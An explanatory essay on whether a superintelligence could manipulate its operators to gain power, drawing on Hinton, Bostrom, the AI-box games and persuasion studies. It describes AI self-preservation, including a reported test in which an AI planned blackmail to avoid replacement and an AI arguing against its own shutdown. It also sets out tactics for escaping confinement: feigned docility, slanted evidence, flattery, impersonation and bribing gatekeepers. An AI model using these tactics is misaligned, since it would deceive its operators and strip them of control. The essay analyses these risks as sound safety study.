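# Could a superintelligence manipulate its operators to gain power, and is that different from deceiving them?

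## The question and Hinton's example

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including social ones. Nobody has built one yet. Much of the worry about such a system is that it might break into computer networks or copy itself onto other servers. But an AI that could only talk might still achieve its goals by influencing the people who run it, since they can change it, give it more access or switch it off.

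Geoffrey Hinton gave a short version of this worry in May 2023, speaking by video to a technology conference. His research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, later won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He had just left Google, partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He said that AIs would have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from everything by Machiavelli, the Renaissance author of a handbook on winning and keeping power. Even if they could not pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023). He added that if you can manipulate people, "you can invade a building in Washington without ever ..." (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

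The building is the United States Capitol. On 6 January 2021 President Donald Trump, who had lost the November election and claimed that fraud was the reason, urged a rally near the White House to march to the Capitol, where Congress was counting the electoral votes. Trump went back to the White House. Part of the crowd fought past the police and broke in, and the count stopped for several hours. Hinton did not name Trump in 2023, but in One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) he said that Trump had needed only words to "invade the Capitol without ever going there". Trump denies inciting the riot, and the Senate acquitted him of the charge, so the comparison takes a side in an unresolved dispute about what caused the attack. Its point about AI, that speech can move people to do things the speaker could not do alone, does not depend on who is right.

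### Why an AI would seek control, and how it might get it

Hinton's argument starts with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Their makers therefore have to let them set subgoals, which are goals they pursue because they help with something else. Someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, for example, doesn't need to be told to get to an airport first. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the transcript of a conference interview, Hinton argues that agents will seek more power as a subgoal of almost any task, because power helps with everything else. By the same reasoning they will try to survive, because an agent can't finish its task once it is off. Hinton says the AI would work this out for itself rather than have it built in as an instinct. Egan's August 2025 CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes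 him naming the same two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

(Words like "trying" and "wanting" mean only that the AI's behaviour steers towards some outcome. Whether it feels anything makes no difference to the argument.)

In the Digital Watch transcript, the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, raises with Hinton an objection from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that people would have to design bad intentions into an AI before it acted against them. Hinton replies that a harmless goal is enough. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a newer version of this reply, about an AI with the job of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't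 want it to get rid of them. Yet Hinton expects that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control away from them even if it understood what they meant, because that is how to get things done.

Hinton says that more power would help an agent "other things being equal", but often they are not. Trying to seize control takes effort and may provoke the shutdown that the agent has reason to avoid. An agent whose task ends at five o'clock gains nothing by still running at six. Hinton's argument therefore identifies a reason to seek control that agents with many different goals would share. How strong that reason would be for a particular system depends on the goals it acquired in training and on what it could expect to get away with.

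Hinton attributes AIs' skill at manipulation to how developers train language models. The models learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and, as Hinton remarks in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, "people do a lot of manipulation". To predict what a swindler in a novel will say next, a model has to learn something about how swindlers manipulate their victims. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, describes a television interview in which Hinton included "all the political connivances" in the text that AIs learn from, while explaining how they could stop people from switching them off. Knowing how to manipulate people is not the same as doing it, but the subgoal of control would give an AI a reason to use that skill on the people in charge.

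To show how badly a superintelligence would outmatch its operators, Hinton compares them to three-year-olds. Heren, in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, quotes him telling a British radio presenter that it would not be very difficult to "persuade a bunch of three year olds to cede power to you" by promising them "free candy for a week". In Egan's report, an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy, although "bribe" is the reporter's paraphrase. Neither version requires a trick. The children may well get their candy, but they cannot judge what they are giving up for it.

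Unlike three-year-olds, the people who run an AI can test copies of it, read its logs and ask one another for advice. Hinton also does not think that present systems have anything like an adult's advantage over a toddler. He told One Decision in July 2025 that AIs were already about as persuasive as a person, and he gave much the same estimate in an interview that appeared in November 2026. Researchers can test that estimate with experiments. The claim that AIs will go from rough parity to an adult's advantage over a toddler is a forecast, and it assumes that persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence.

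If all of this holds, an AI doesn't need to break into a system when it can influence somebody who already has access, an idea sometimes called "hacking through people". Human intruders have done this for decades by calling a help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a new password instead of cracking the old one.

Hinton usually applies the idea to the off switch. When an interviewer on One Decision asked whether people couldn't just turn an AI off at the wall, he called that the obvious sensible question but saw two problems. First, the AI could tell the people in charge of the button about all the terrible things that would happen if they pressed it. Second, it might interfere with whatever connects the button to the machines, which would be ordinary hacking.

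Hinton continued to make this point in 2026. In September, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the US government shut down AI systems that looked dangerous, but another Republican's objection blocked it. That same week, Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He explained why in an interview for the American television programme *Firing Line*, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 published in translation as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He argued that a person would have to hold the switch, since nobody would want an AI to hold it, and that a superintelligence would give that person an extremely convincing explanation of why not to press it.

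### The operators and what they control

The operators of an AI are the people who run it and can change it, shut it down or grant it access. They include the developers who train it, the administrators who maintain its machines, the managers who decide where to use it and the officials who have authority over it. A member of the public who chats with the AI may be greatly influenced by it, but is not an operator because they cannot retrain it or shut it down.

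Operators can grant an AI more computing power, an internet connection, passwords, money, or permission to act without asking first. They can also refuse any of these, retrain the AI, or replace it. Hardly any operator can do all of this, so an AI that wins over one operator gets only what that person can provide. A night-shift administrator can delay a shutdown by a few hours but probably can't approve an internet connection. A government minister might be able to order a shutdown but not know which building the machines are in.

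### One shutdown, several ways to delay it

Suppose an administrator is due to shut down an AI at six on a Friday evening and replace it with a newer model, and the AI wants her to wait until Monday.

Anything it tells her for that purpose is persuasion in the widest sense, which means trying to change what someone believes or does through communication. Rational persuasion gives her reasons and evidence she can weigh for herself. The AI might tell her that it is halfway through a billing job for a hospital, that stopping now would corrupt the records, and where to find the log. She can read the log, ring the hospital, or decide to stop the job even if some records are corrupted. The AI would benefit from the delay, so she has good reason to check its argument carefully, but that benefit does not make the argument bad.

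Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works against good reasoning, for example through guilt, flattery or pressure. Here the AI says nothing about the hospital. It reminds her that the last shutdown she ran went wrong and that her colleagues had to cover for her, and it tells her that nobody else on the team has treated it so decently. It raises the subject only at five minutes to six, so that she has no time to think. Each statement may be true, but none helps her judge whether the shutdown is a good idea. They only affect how she will feel about carrying it out. Philosophers disagree about the definition of manipulation, and about whether deception is a kind of manipulation or the reverse.

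Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something false, though some philosophers add further conditions. Suppose the hospital job finished at four o'clock and the AI tells the administrator that the job is still running. That is a lie, a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. The AI could also deceive her without lying, by starting a pointless calculation so that the activity monitor shows a heavy load and she concludes that the job is still running.

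Coercion gets someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. For example, the AI tells the administrator that it will send her private messages to everyone in the company if she goes ahead. Hinton often mentions a test much like this. As he describes it on One Decision, researchers let an AI see emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that the engineer was about to replace it with a better AI, and it came up with a plan to blackmail the engineer. Such a threat need not contain any false statements, and the victim knows what is going on.

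It is unclear whether bribery counts as manipulation. If the AI offers the administrator a share tip worth a year's salary, she can refuse, and the tip may be sound. Between adults, that looks like a corrupt bargain. Bribing a three-year-old with candy looks more like manipulation, because it exploits the child's inability to weigh candy against anything else. Which description fits a superintelligence bribing its operators depends on how much more intelligent it is than they are.

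Hinton does not make these distinctions, and his examples involve different kinds of influence. In 2023 he warned that people "won't realize what's going on", which describes covert influence, the kind people do not notice or understand. But the person holding the off switch in his later interviews knows that the AI is arguing for its survival. If the terrible consequences it describes are real, and the person can check them, the AI is using rational persuasion, and leaving it on may be the right decision. If it has made them up, it is deceiving them. The AI stays on in both cases, which is perhaps why Hinton has had little need for the distinction.

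### What the example leaves open

Whether an AI could influence its operators as much as Hinton expects depends on how persuasive it can become and how well people resist. Whether that influence would give it power is a separate question. Power is a lasting ability to decide what happens, including whether the AI is shut down, retrained or given resources. An administrator who agrees to wait until Monday gives the AI only a weekend. To gain power, the AI would have to use that time to get something she could not take back, or persuade her and whoever replaces her again every Friday. The Capitol riot also failed to turn influence into lasting power. The crowd got into the building, but Congress finished the count before dawn, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later.

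Whether manipulation and deception are one problem or two is a separate question, and the answer affects what a developer should do. A company that treated them as one problem might train its AI never to state a falsehood, and check everything it told the administrator against the system's records. This would catch the false claim that the hospital job was still running, but not the reminder that her last shutdown went wrong, because that was true.

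## The case that a superintelligence could win over its operators

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an older and fuller version of Hinton's worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks how an AI that starts out as mere software could end up in control of the world. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, hacking, inventing technology, earning money and social manipulation. He calls each a "superpower" in an AI that excels at it. An AI that excelled at social manipulation could recruit human supporters and talk governments into a course of action. If its makers had confined it, it could persuade its guards to let it out.

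Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower includes rhetoric and persuasion generally, not just guilt, flattery and pressure, so an AI that won its release with an honest argument would also have used it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on superpowers, points out that he measures them against the other agents nearby, so they depend on the gap in ability between the AI and its guards.

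The takeover story has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. Second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, and its abilities grow rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become and acting docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades its gatekeepers to give it internet access or hacks its way out. Once online, it can raise money and persuade people to do physical work for it. Fourth, it acts openly, but only when it is too strong for anyone to stop. In this story, feigned docility keeps the operators from shutting the AI down, while persuasion gets it internet access, and an AI might be good at one and bad at the other.

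An AI that was good enough at improving itself could build whatever skills it lacked, including empathy and political sense. A young AI might well be superb at mathematics and hopeless with people. Bostrom thinks people expect the same of a superintelligence because they have in mind present-day computers and the people who like them. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and a person to be more like the gap between a person and a beetle than the gap between a genius and other people.

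The AI would also need little human help. Bostrom retells a scenario in which it designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. "A single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough, and finding such a person takes no superhuman skill, since fraudsters find gullible strangers every day. But an AI that can email strangers has already got past its operators, who are the hardest people to persuade because they knew it might be dangerous and kept it offline for that reason.

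Bostrom offers the story as an illustration, and assumes an AI that has no rivals and already wants power. He does not measure how hard it would be to persuade a careful gatekeeper. Neither does *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a paper about confined AIs that can only answer questions. It calls the risk serious but difficult to model, assumes that at least one of the AI's possible answers would lead to its release, and looks for safeguards that would work anyway. That assumption is sensible for designing safeguards, but it is not evidence that such an answer exists.

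### The AI-box experiments

People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who came up with the protein scenario, that a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed machine with a single text channel. When he answered that it would talk its way out, they said they could always refuse. To get some evidence, he played the AI himself in March 2002, in a private text chat with Nathan Russell, who would get $10 if he didn't let the AI out. Russell let it out. David McFadzean knew about that game but still could not imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind. He played in July for $20 and also let the AI out.

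The players in those two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, which he says he had followed voluntarily when he played the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly and voluntarily. The person playing the AI cannot offer real money or make real threats, but controls much of the fiction. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one. Both players then treat the cure as real, and the AI player decides the result of any test.

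Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a winning transcript would say they would never have fallen for it.

He later played three more games, which he describes in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. This time people offered to pay him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in one case, if he could get them to release him. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

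Five games are very little evidence of how often this would work. If the AI player had the same chance in every game, three wins in five would be compatible with any chance from about 15 to 95 per cent. The games also differed in how much money was at stake. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. That is consistent with real money making people more stubborn, but three wins placed at random among five games would produce the same pattern three times in ten. The later gatekeepers also seemed to him curious rather than truly convinced that nobody could persuade them.

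Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they count against the common assumption that if you can't imagine what would persuade you, nothing would. Russell and McFadzean had both reasoned roughly this way, and both let him out. Yudkowsky argues that failing to think of a convincing argument shows only that you haven't found one yet.

Because of the secrecy, nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. It might have been an argument about AI, pity, tiredness, or a wish to make the danger look real. Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody and that there was no "super-clever special trick". His two losses are some evidence that the players did not stage the wins. Outsiders can't know whether he lied to the gatekeepers while playing the AI, so the games have no bearing on whether manipulation and deception are different problems.

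AI-box experiments also differ from the real situation. The gatekeeper knows that there is no AI, and that opening the box means losing a few dollars and won't kill anyone. A real operator could fetch a colleague, run a test that the AI did not control, or go home. On the other hand, a real superintelligence would be much cleverer than Yudkowsky, would have longer than an evening, and could offer things that actually worked. It could also escape without the operator formally agreeing to release it. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the player in the AI's role designed nanobots, the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers checked them, and the nanobots went out into the atmosphere. That would have been an escape in real life, but it didn't count as one under Yudkowsky's rules.

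Other people have played the game since, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and calls getting out "ridiculously easy" compared with what most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. Some players have published their logs, but these seem to come mostly from games that the gatekeeper won, so the public record probably makes the AI's task look harder than it was. Hobbyists have also tried the game with language models, but a game with a model as the gatekeeper is weak evidence about people, who have jobs to lose and colleagues to answer to.

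### Ways to reach an operator

The transcripts of the successful attempts are secret, so examples of how an AI could win over its operators have to come from elsewhere. Suppose an AI works on a company's sealed internal network and a security manager can open a connection to the outside.

The AI might have a good case. For example, its software may lack security patches that it could fetch if it had a connection, and the manager can check this. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most persuasion works like this, because the easiest way to convince people that something is in their interests is for it to be true. Binder compares such an AI to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps a small margin on each trade. The firm gets rich while its customers benefit from being able to trade at once. An AI that was extremely good at spotting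 actions that helped both the operator and itself could prosper in the same way. Binder thinks this alone could make it superhumanly persuasive, even before it did anything underhand. The manager need not believe anything false, since she may be right about the patches and never ask what else the AI would do with the connection.

The AI could also bargain with her by offering something she wants for herself. Suppose she is three weeks behind on an audit, and the AI offers to finish it tonight if she opens the connection until morning. Both can keep their word, so this doesn't require a false belief either. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a larger version, in which an AI picks several ambitious people and helps them take over a country, though its author expects an AI to have quicker options. Those people could know who was helping them, as long as they wanted power enough to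 accept the help.

Now suppose the manager asks how other companies have fared with similar connections. The AI finds twelve cases but describes only the nine that went well. Everything it tells her is true, but it relies on her concluding that the connection is safer than it is. If she knew that it had picked the cases to suit itself, she could allow for that.

An AI could win over an operator through flattery and attachment, which don't depend on evidence. It might ask how her father's operation went and praise the report her boss never read. After a year of this, refusing it a network connection could feel like letting down a friend. The praise may be deserved, and people often enjoy compliments they know are inflated. But if she is attached to the AI because she believes it wishes her well, and it doesn't, the AI is deceiving her. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* lists feigned benevolence,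 blackmail and bribery among the ways a confined AI might get out.

An operator who relies on an AI's advice may not notice when it is persuading them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should picture such an AI as an adviser who is nearly always right, rather than as a salesman. In its example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. After that the politician listens. Later the AI fabricates a report that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has charts showing the adviser's bad record, and angry emails arrive that appear to be from voters, some of them written by the AI. When the politician asks for the case on the other side, the AI supplies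 the weakest arguments it can find.

That plot needs a false belief about the adviser, although the AI earned the trust behind it with good advice. Reliance on the AI can also let it succeed without a false belief. If the security manager has approved four hundred network changes on the AI's recommendation and every one was fine, she may approve the next without reading it, even though it opens the connection. She has no belief about the connection, true or false, but she trusts the AI more than she should. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats dependence on a question-answering AI as a danger separate from social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access.

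True figures can make people feel as guilty as invented ones. For example, an AI with a promising design for a malaria vaccine could tell its manager how many children are likely to die while a committee decides whether the AI may share it. Creating urgency more often requires lying, because most decisions can wait until morning. But an AI could hold its request until a real emergency occurred.

If an AI can carry out a threat, the threat can work without anyone believing something false. In the blackmail test that Hinton describes, for example, the AI had already seen the emails about the engineer's affair. But most threats from a sealed network would be bluffs, which work only on people who believe them. Some people guessed that Yudkowsky had won by threatening to destroy the world as soon as he got out, unless the gatekeeper released him at once. An AI that can carry out its threat only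 after its release has given the gatekeeper a good reason not to release it, and Yudkowsky replied that a sensible gatekeeper would just keep saying no.

False identity always requires a false belief. For example, the AI might message the manager as her own director and order her to open the connection. An AI has already pretended to be someone else, though not to an operator. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a study in which Zurich researchers had the language model GPT-4o argue with people on the discussion site Reddit without telling them. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch was most struck by how easily it lied. But apart from false identity and slanted evidence, an AI could use all of these methods on an operator who had all her facts right.

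### Whether the best human persuaders set the limit

None of these methods is new, and people have learned to live with other people who use them. The case for worrying about a superintelligence therefore depends on how much better than people it could become. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, addresses this in a second article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), which divides human ability into rough tiers. At the bottom is the median person, then the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale. At the top are the best there have been, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Donald Trump on television. Linch places today's AIs well within this range.

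Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean persuasion that is clearly better than that of the best human persuaders in several important respects. Linch pictures an AI that is a substantially better politician than Clinton and a better diplomat than Zhou. It would not need hypnosis, an irresistible argument, or a string of words that hijacks the brain as malicious code hijacks a program. Linch thinks AIs could become much more persuasive than the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.

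These examples suggest that the human peak might not be a limit, because different people excelled at different kinds of persuasion. Clinton and Zhou Enlai had different strengths, and nobody has been the best at television, diplomacy and founding a religion. An AI that equalled each of these people at their own speciality would have a wider range than any human persuader in history. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues more simply that if powerful figures from the past could gain power through persuasion, so could a superintelligence. Their careers do show that talk can take someone a long way, but these leaders also had luck and often a country in crisis, and equally gifted talkers who had neither have been forgotten.

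A reader's comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that people may already be close to the limit of persuasive skill. Persuading others has long helped people have and raise children, so evolution has had time to make human minds good at it. Evolution did not select for mathematical skill in the same way, so a machine can overtake people there more easily. The commenter is only half convinced, since language models already persuade fairly well. Even if human brains are near the limit of what a single brain can do in conversation, an AI has advantages that do not depend on being a better talker.

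A superintelligence can run many copies of itself at once. While one talks to the security manager, others can help her deputy write a risk assessment and summarise the week's news for her boss. In the story about the politician, the evidence against the adviser seems to come from half a dozen independent sources, but all of them lead back to the same AI. A human conspiracy would need half a dozen people who could keep a secret to do the same. The copies need some way to coordinate, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that shared documents would be enough. The paper also recommends that governments avoid giving an AI one large memory that all its copies can use.

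An AI can also be patient. A con artist who spends a year giving someone honest advice to win their trust needs an income in the meantime, whereas an AI can give that advice as part of its job. Patience is less useful to an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon.

A superintelligence may also know its operator extremely well. An assistant that reads her email and drafts her reports can learn which kinds of evidence convince her, whom she trusts and when she is tired. Confinement helps because an AI on a sealed machine knows only what its training data contained and what people have typed to it since. This is one reason a gatekeeper who keeps to the point is safer than one who chats.

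An AI could also practise persuasion far more than a person can. A salesman might make twenty pitches in a day. An AI whose copies held a hundred thousand conversations could try two openings on Monday and know by the evening which worked better, if its developers or its copies kept track of the results. The AI would not have to intend this. Linch counts as persuasion the habits that training can produce without any plan on the AI's part, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But it is easier to record whether an AI pleased a user for ten minutes than to gather many examples of it getting a wary administrator to break a rule. Such successes are much rarer, and an AI could not practise for them many times without somebody noticing.

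*Levels of superpersuasion* doubts that intelligence can make up for every handicap. A superhuman chess program will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and an AI limited to five hundred words might fail to talk an ordinary person into something terrible. The paper considers AI unlikely to become more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each person or be in a great many places at once. But Linch fears something close to such a leader, so the two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest.

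Most of the December article predates a November report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all of AI research by itself, and leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority. If AI research is fully automated first, events would be closer to Bostrom's order, in which the AI makes itself superintelligent before it tries to manipulate its gatekeepers. The gatekeepers would then have had little chance to practise resisting an AI that was only slightly more persuasive than Bill Clinton.

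## The case that people are hard to persuade

The case so far has mostly been about how clever the persuader is and how many copies of it can talk at once. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, studies listeners, and he thinks they are much harder to fool than most people suppose.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people have mental habits, which he calls "open vigilance", that let in most useful messages and keep out most harmful ones. A listener usually accepts a claim that fits what she already believes, but wants a reason to change her mind if it doesn't. That reason may be an argument she can follow, or a source that knows more than she does, has been right before and has nothing to gain by misleading her. Otherwise she keeps her old belief, even if the new claim is true. Mercier therefore thinks that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and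 says in the magazine Reason that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas."

Hugo Mercier gives an evolutionary explanation for why people are hard to persuade. If early humans had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he contrasts people with the other great apes, which distrust one another and communicate far less. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts a version of this argument, under which it should be hard for someone you don't trust to manipulate you.

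Suppose the security manager's AI asks her to connect it to the internet. The request conflicts with her belief that her company sealed the network for a reason, and the AI has an obvious interest in her answer. If Mercier is right, she will probably refuse unless the AI gives her a very good argument.

But checking a source's record does not protect people from an AI that has earned a good one, like the AI that was right about the infrastructure bill. The evolutionary argument applies only to people and machines the listener does not trust. A critic who reviewed Mercier's book on the site Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not very gullible but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

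Some evidence suggests that people are less guarded with an AI than with a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were led to think they came from a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. But few people care much when they exercise, and an operator whose job is to question the AI has more reason to argue.

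In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans talk to an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the checkable claims the AI made in favour of the theories were false, yet people trusted AI more after hearing them. Across all the experiments, people who already trusted AI changed their minds more and people who used it often changed them less, and an operator might well both trust AI and use it often.

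These studies show that trust matters and that a misleading AI can gain some of it. It is still conjecture that an AI could build up an operator's trust over months and then use it to get something she would otherwise refuse.

### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have strong reasons to find out what persuades people, and many have tested their methods on real voters. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a randomly chosen group of voters and left others uncontacted. They added nine experiments of their own from 2015 and 2016, run with a door-to-door canvassing organisation, which gave them more than ten times as much evidence on personal contact as earlier research had provided. In both sets, the average effect on whom people voted for in a general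 election was zero. Most of this evidence is about letters, phone calls and visits. Their best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, but it is based on fewer studies.

Opposing messages cancelling each other out cannot explain the result. Voters were assigned to groups at random, so the opposing campaign could not tell which voters were in which group and could not aim its replies at one of them. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have already heard the arguments and kept as much of the information as they care to. Most voters decide by the candidate's party anyway.

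Many people expected AI to change this. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also thinks that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The models have improved since 2024, but in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuasiveness is still the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get people's attention or change a view they already hold.

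Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use an AI that out-argues experts, the effects should be visible outside the laboratory, but finds no evidence of them. This is stronger evidence against mass persuasion than against an AI manipulating one administrator, which outsiders might never notice.

An operator also differs from a voter. She reads what the AI writes as part of her job, so it already has her attention, and there may be no opponent to point out what it left out. Kalla and Broockman's exceptions suggest that this matters. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where people had no party label to guide them. Campaigns also often persuaded people months before a general election, though the effect faded before the vote. That fading would not matter if an AI could get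 the manager to open the connection the same afternoon. Still, applying these findings to an operator is a guess, and a strict security rule might guide her decision much as a party label guides a voter's.

### Twelve weeks with one chatbot

An operator may also use the same system for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject came up naturally. By the end, they had moved about 0.05 points further towards the chatbot's side on a five-point scale than people whose chatbot had no such instruction. In another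 group, one open argument with an AI about basic income moved people by 0.49 points, roughly ten times as much.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. An operator who asks an AI every day which changes are safe to approve would give it many more openings.

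But the rarity of these conversations doesn't explain the whole result. For people who had at least one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.09 points. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more of these conversations but did not change their minds more. The chatbot's remarks may have been too brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

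Those who had trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to change their opinions more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives little support to the idea that months of familiarity make people easy to persuade. However, it dealt with hints about a political opinion, and an AI could openly ask its operator for what it wants and argue for it. Hinton's AI at the off switch does this, and open argument was much more effective than hinting in this experiment.

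Current experiments also don't suggest that an AI would become much more persuasive by knowing its operator well. AISI found that personalising messages added less than one percentage point to their effect. But researchers usually personalise messages using a few facts about someone's background and opinions, and an assistant that handles the operator's email would know far more.

### The people an average leaves out

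The average effect of persuasion can be zero even if a few people are easy to persuade, and an AI may need to persuade only one of them. Good evidence that people differ in this way comes from the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's study, which ran experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017).

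Costello and colleagues found a similar spread. They estimated how much more people would believe a conspiracy theory if the AI argued for it rather than against it. The difference was 17.5 points out of 100 for the quarter of people who were hardest to move, and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest.

The most susceptible person may also do something that nobody else would. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, an interview with Mercier, describes the rumour that a political campaign chief was running a child sex ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Millions of people spread it. One man went to the restaurant with an assault rifle and shot open a door that he thought led to a dungeon but that led to a computer closet. Mercier can fairly point out that few of those millions acted as if the rumour were true, but one believer was enough to endanger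 the people in the restaurant.

An AI would still have to find someone susceptible among the people who can help it. A campaign can search a whole electorate, and even then the canvassers needed large experiments because they could not tell in advance who would respond. A company might have only four administrators, hired partly for being careful. If a connection needs approval from several of them, persuading the most susceptible one is not enough. There is solid evidence that some people are much easier to persuade than others, but we can only guess whether an AI would find one of them in the right job.

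### Whether the facts set a limit

The newest experiments seem to count against the sceptics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AIs changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, is reassured that the AIs did this mainly by producing more information, faster. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (July 2026), he argues that if persuasion takes evidence, what anyone can talk people into ultimately depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". A more intelligent AI would then be better at persuading people of things the evidence supports, but not much better at persuading them of anything else.

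Another experiment supports his view that facts are important. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines why conversations with an AI weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers halved the length of the AI's replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person. It fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without factual evidence and arguments. If flattery or a friendly manner had caused most of the effect, removing the facts should have reduced it much less.

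That study gives less reason to rely on people's vigilance. The AI was about as effective whether or not people knew that it was trying to change their minds, although Mercier expects listeners to check a source's motives. Perhaps good evidence made up for the motive. If so, a manager who knows that her AI wants an internet connection may still find its reasons convincing.

One reply to Stafford is that an AI can make facts up or choose them selectively, and experiments support this. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, an AI that was free to lie raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false. People responded to statements that looked like facts, which they could not check during the conversation.

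When the researchers told an AI to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them hardly changed. So sticking to the truth does limit an AI, as Stafford would expect, but not completely. Some of the remaining effect in favour of the theories seems to have come from true facts that the AI selected to mislead.

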